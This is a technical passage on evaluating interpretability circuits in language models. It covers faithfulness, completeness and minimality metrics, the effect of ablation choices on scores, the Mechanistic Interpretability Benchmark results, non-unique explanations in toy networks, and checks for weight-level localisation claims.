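Here m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The researcher measures m(circuit) after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(empty) after ablating everything. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80. Faithfulness is a recovery score with the fully ablated model as its lower reference point.

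A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out something important. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce an output of 1. A circuit that contains only A also outputs 1, so its faithfulness is perfect. The missing head shows up only in a test of completeness, which removes the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the full model:

incompleteness for K = |m(circuit without K) − m(full model without K)|

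When K is head A, removing K makes the circuit output 0, but the full model still outputs 1 without it. In a complete circuit, the gap between the two outputs is small for every set K of the circuit's components.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every part v, there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which this difference is large:

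contribution of v = |m(circuit without K) − m(circuit without K and v)|

The heads in K are removed first so that backup heads count as part of the circuit. In a circuit that contains both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing it after B lowers the output from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. A head is excluded if removing it makes no difference in any combination. These definitions come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who mapped the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small in 2023. Their circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million possible sets K, far too many to test.

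In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They examined six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

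### How the score changes with the ablation

Wang and colleagues originally measured the faithfulness of the name circuit in GPT-2 small at 87%. This score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so a circuit with a difference of 3.48 would score 87% if the full model's was 4. For this measurement, they replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs and treated each token position separately.

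Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Scores were much higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and lower when they used resampled activations instead of averages. Scores also fell when they ablated the excluded parts at every token position, not just at positions outside the circuit's specification. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the method that best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it.

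A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the name circuit.

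An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Scores for the name circuit varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

There is often no single correct ablation, because each one tests a slightly different task. Setting the excluded parts to zero tests whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next and pick the right one. Replacing their activations with averages from similar sentences tests only whether it can pick the right name, because those averages already indicate that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, changing the ablation alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

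### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make such comparisons fairer. Its circuit track fixes the prompts, the ablation and the metric for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours (simple ones) and school science. The track pairs each prompt with a fixed second prompt, such as the same question with its answers reordered. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from this second prompt.

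The benchmark also avoids choosing one circuit size. Each method supplies circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to half of them, and two scores summarise their faithfulness:

CPR = average faithfulness across circuit sizes

CMD = average of |1 − faithfulness| across circuit sizes

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. Suppose a method's faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but its CMD is 0.5 because none of them does. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that push the model away from the right answer.

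Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. Another discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others, then used an optimisation program to choose among the rest. These are some of the CMD scores on hidden test data, where lower is better:

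| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random importance | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching with partner prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
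| Consistent connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The better methods clearly beat random circuits, but none is best in every case. Choosing consistent connections gave the best score in the table on the name task and by far the worst non-random score on multiple choice in Llama-3.1. The advantage of partner prompts over averages comes partly from the benchmark, which uses partner prompts to evaluate every circuit.

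Small differences in CMD are also weak evidence about small circuits. The score averages over circuits containing from 0% to 100% of the connections, so those below 1% account for only a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% and matched the model from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, better than most of the results in the table.

Researchers have since tested other methods on the benchmark. RelP, a gradient method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and came second on the other two.

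*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds tests that remove the circuit's heads from the model, which can reveal backups that ordinary faithfulness tests miss. Across 12 combinations of model and task, its method, JuntaLearner, did better on these tests than a rival method, MAttr. MAttr had a higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. The average CMD, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, each of which includes many connections.

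The methods in these results rank activations or connections within one model. None of them copies weights between models or splits weights into parts, so it is not yet known how the weight-level methods compare on this benchmark.

### When several explanations pass

A high score would be more convincing if only one explanation could achieve it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one can, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

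Researchers ran every possible circuit in one network with all other parts removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to explain each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 sets of gates fitted each circuit's activations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

Starting from an algorithm and searching for the neurons that carry it out can give more than one answer. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps, so that changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

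The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety is probably harmless, because adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Running a circuit on its own tests only whether it is sufficient, so completeness tests would rule out some of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the options to one. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should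 show why.

A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more to an auditor who wants to know which weights cause a behaviour. Two incompatible circuits might predict the same outputs today but different outputs after an edit.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disputes arise because researchers claim more than their experiments can support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels. Take the behaviour of refusing harmful requests:

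- **Association.** A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that the information is readable there. It does not show that the layer produces the refusal.
- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. The same change may fail on a new kind of prompt, and other parts may have the same effect.
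- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt on which the model complied, a researcher can ask what change would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that prompt and does not automatically extend to others.

On this view, restoring an activation shows that a part is sufficient to shift the behaviour. Calling the part "the mechanism" also implies that it is necessary and that no other part is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what the model would have done on the same input without the part.

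A researcher can test whether a part is necessary by rerunning the prompt with it removed, but Joshi and colleagues say that anyone claiming necessity also has to specify what stays fixed.

They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In this pilot study, they had to assign causal meanings to ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use more loosely. The finding is about how the papers describe their results, so it does not mean that half of the results are wrong.

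Copying the weights of early neurons from a tuned Llama model into its base model can reproduce much of an instruction-following behaviour on the tested prompts. To show that training stored the behaviour only in those neurons, researchers also need evidence that the behaviour fails without the changes to those neurons and that copying other sets of neurons would not work as well.

### Checks for claims about weights

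No single test can establish a location, but several together can rule out the most common mistakes. The table at the end of this section lists six checks and shows how far three weight-level methods have passed them. "Passed" applies only to the behaviours tested, "partly" means the result was mixed or the control incomplete, and "untested" means the main studies of the method do not report the check.

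The complement test changes everything except the proposed location. Nief and colleagues grafted tuned weights everywhere except the first actor's name and the last token, and recovered almost nothing, so their proposed location passed. Sun and colleagues ablated their top components but did not run the complement test, which would have meant copying all the other tuned weights into the base model. The equivalent test for parameter decomposition removes the chosen parts from the full model, and doing this erased the abbreviations for numpy and pandas.

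A random control needs to have the same kind and number of weights as the proposed location. Sun and colleagues compared their components with random ones, but the heads and neurons they compared had very different numbers of weights. In grafting, masks learned for one task did little for unrelated tasks, which provides a partial control. In parameter decomposition, removing other query subcomponents did not disturb attention to recent tokens, but those subcomponents were not matched for size.

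None of the three methods has been tested by comparing the best possible edit trained at the chosen location with the best possible edits trained at random locations. That test undermined the localisation claim about the 16 truthfulness heads.

Parameter decomposition does well on the checks for side effects and prediction in the numpy and pandas swap. It does worse on repeatability across runs and holds up only under moderate adversarial ablation. Sparse training, which is not in the table, has produced one of the clearest successful predictions, about how models close long nested lists.

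| Check | Error it catches | Grafting | Weight patching | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement test | The behaviour does not need the proposed location | Passed for token positions | Partly | Passed for numpy and pandas |
| Matched random parts | Any set of the same kind and size would work | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Best possible edit | Other locations fail only because the edit there was poor | Untested | Untested | Untested |
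| Side effects | The change damages or alters the model in general | Partly | Partly | Passed for numpy and pandas |
| Repetition across seeds and phrasings | The location depends on one run or one wording | Passed for phrasings, untested for seeds | Partly, across tasks and models | Mixed across seeds |
| Prediction of an untried intervention | The explanation fits only the experiments that produced it | Untested | Partly, when copying groups of neurons | Passed for the abbreviation swap |
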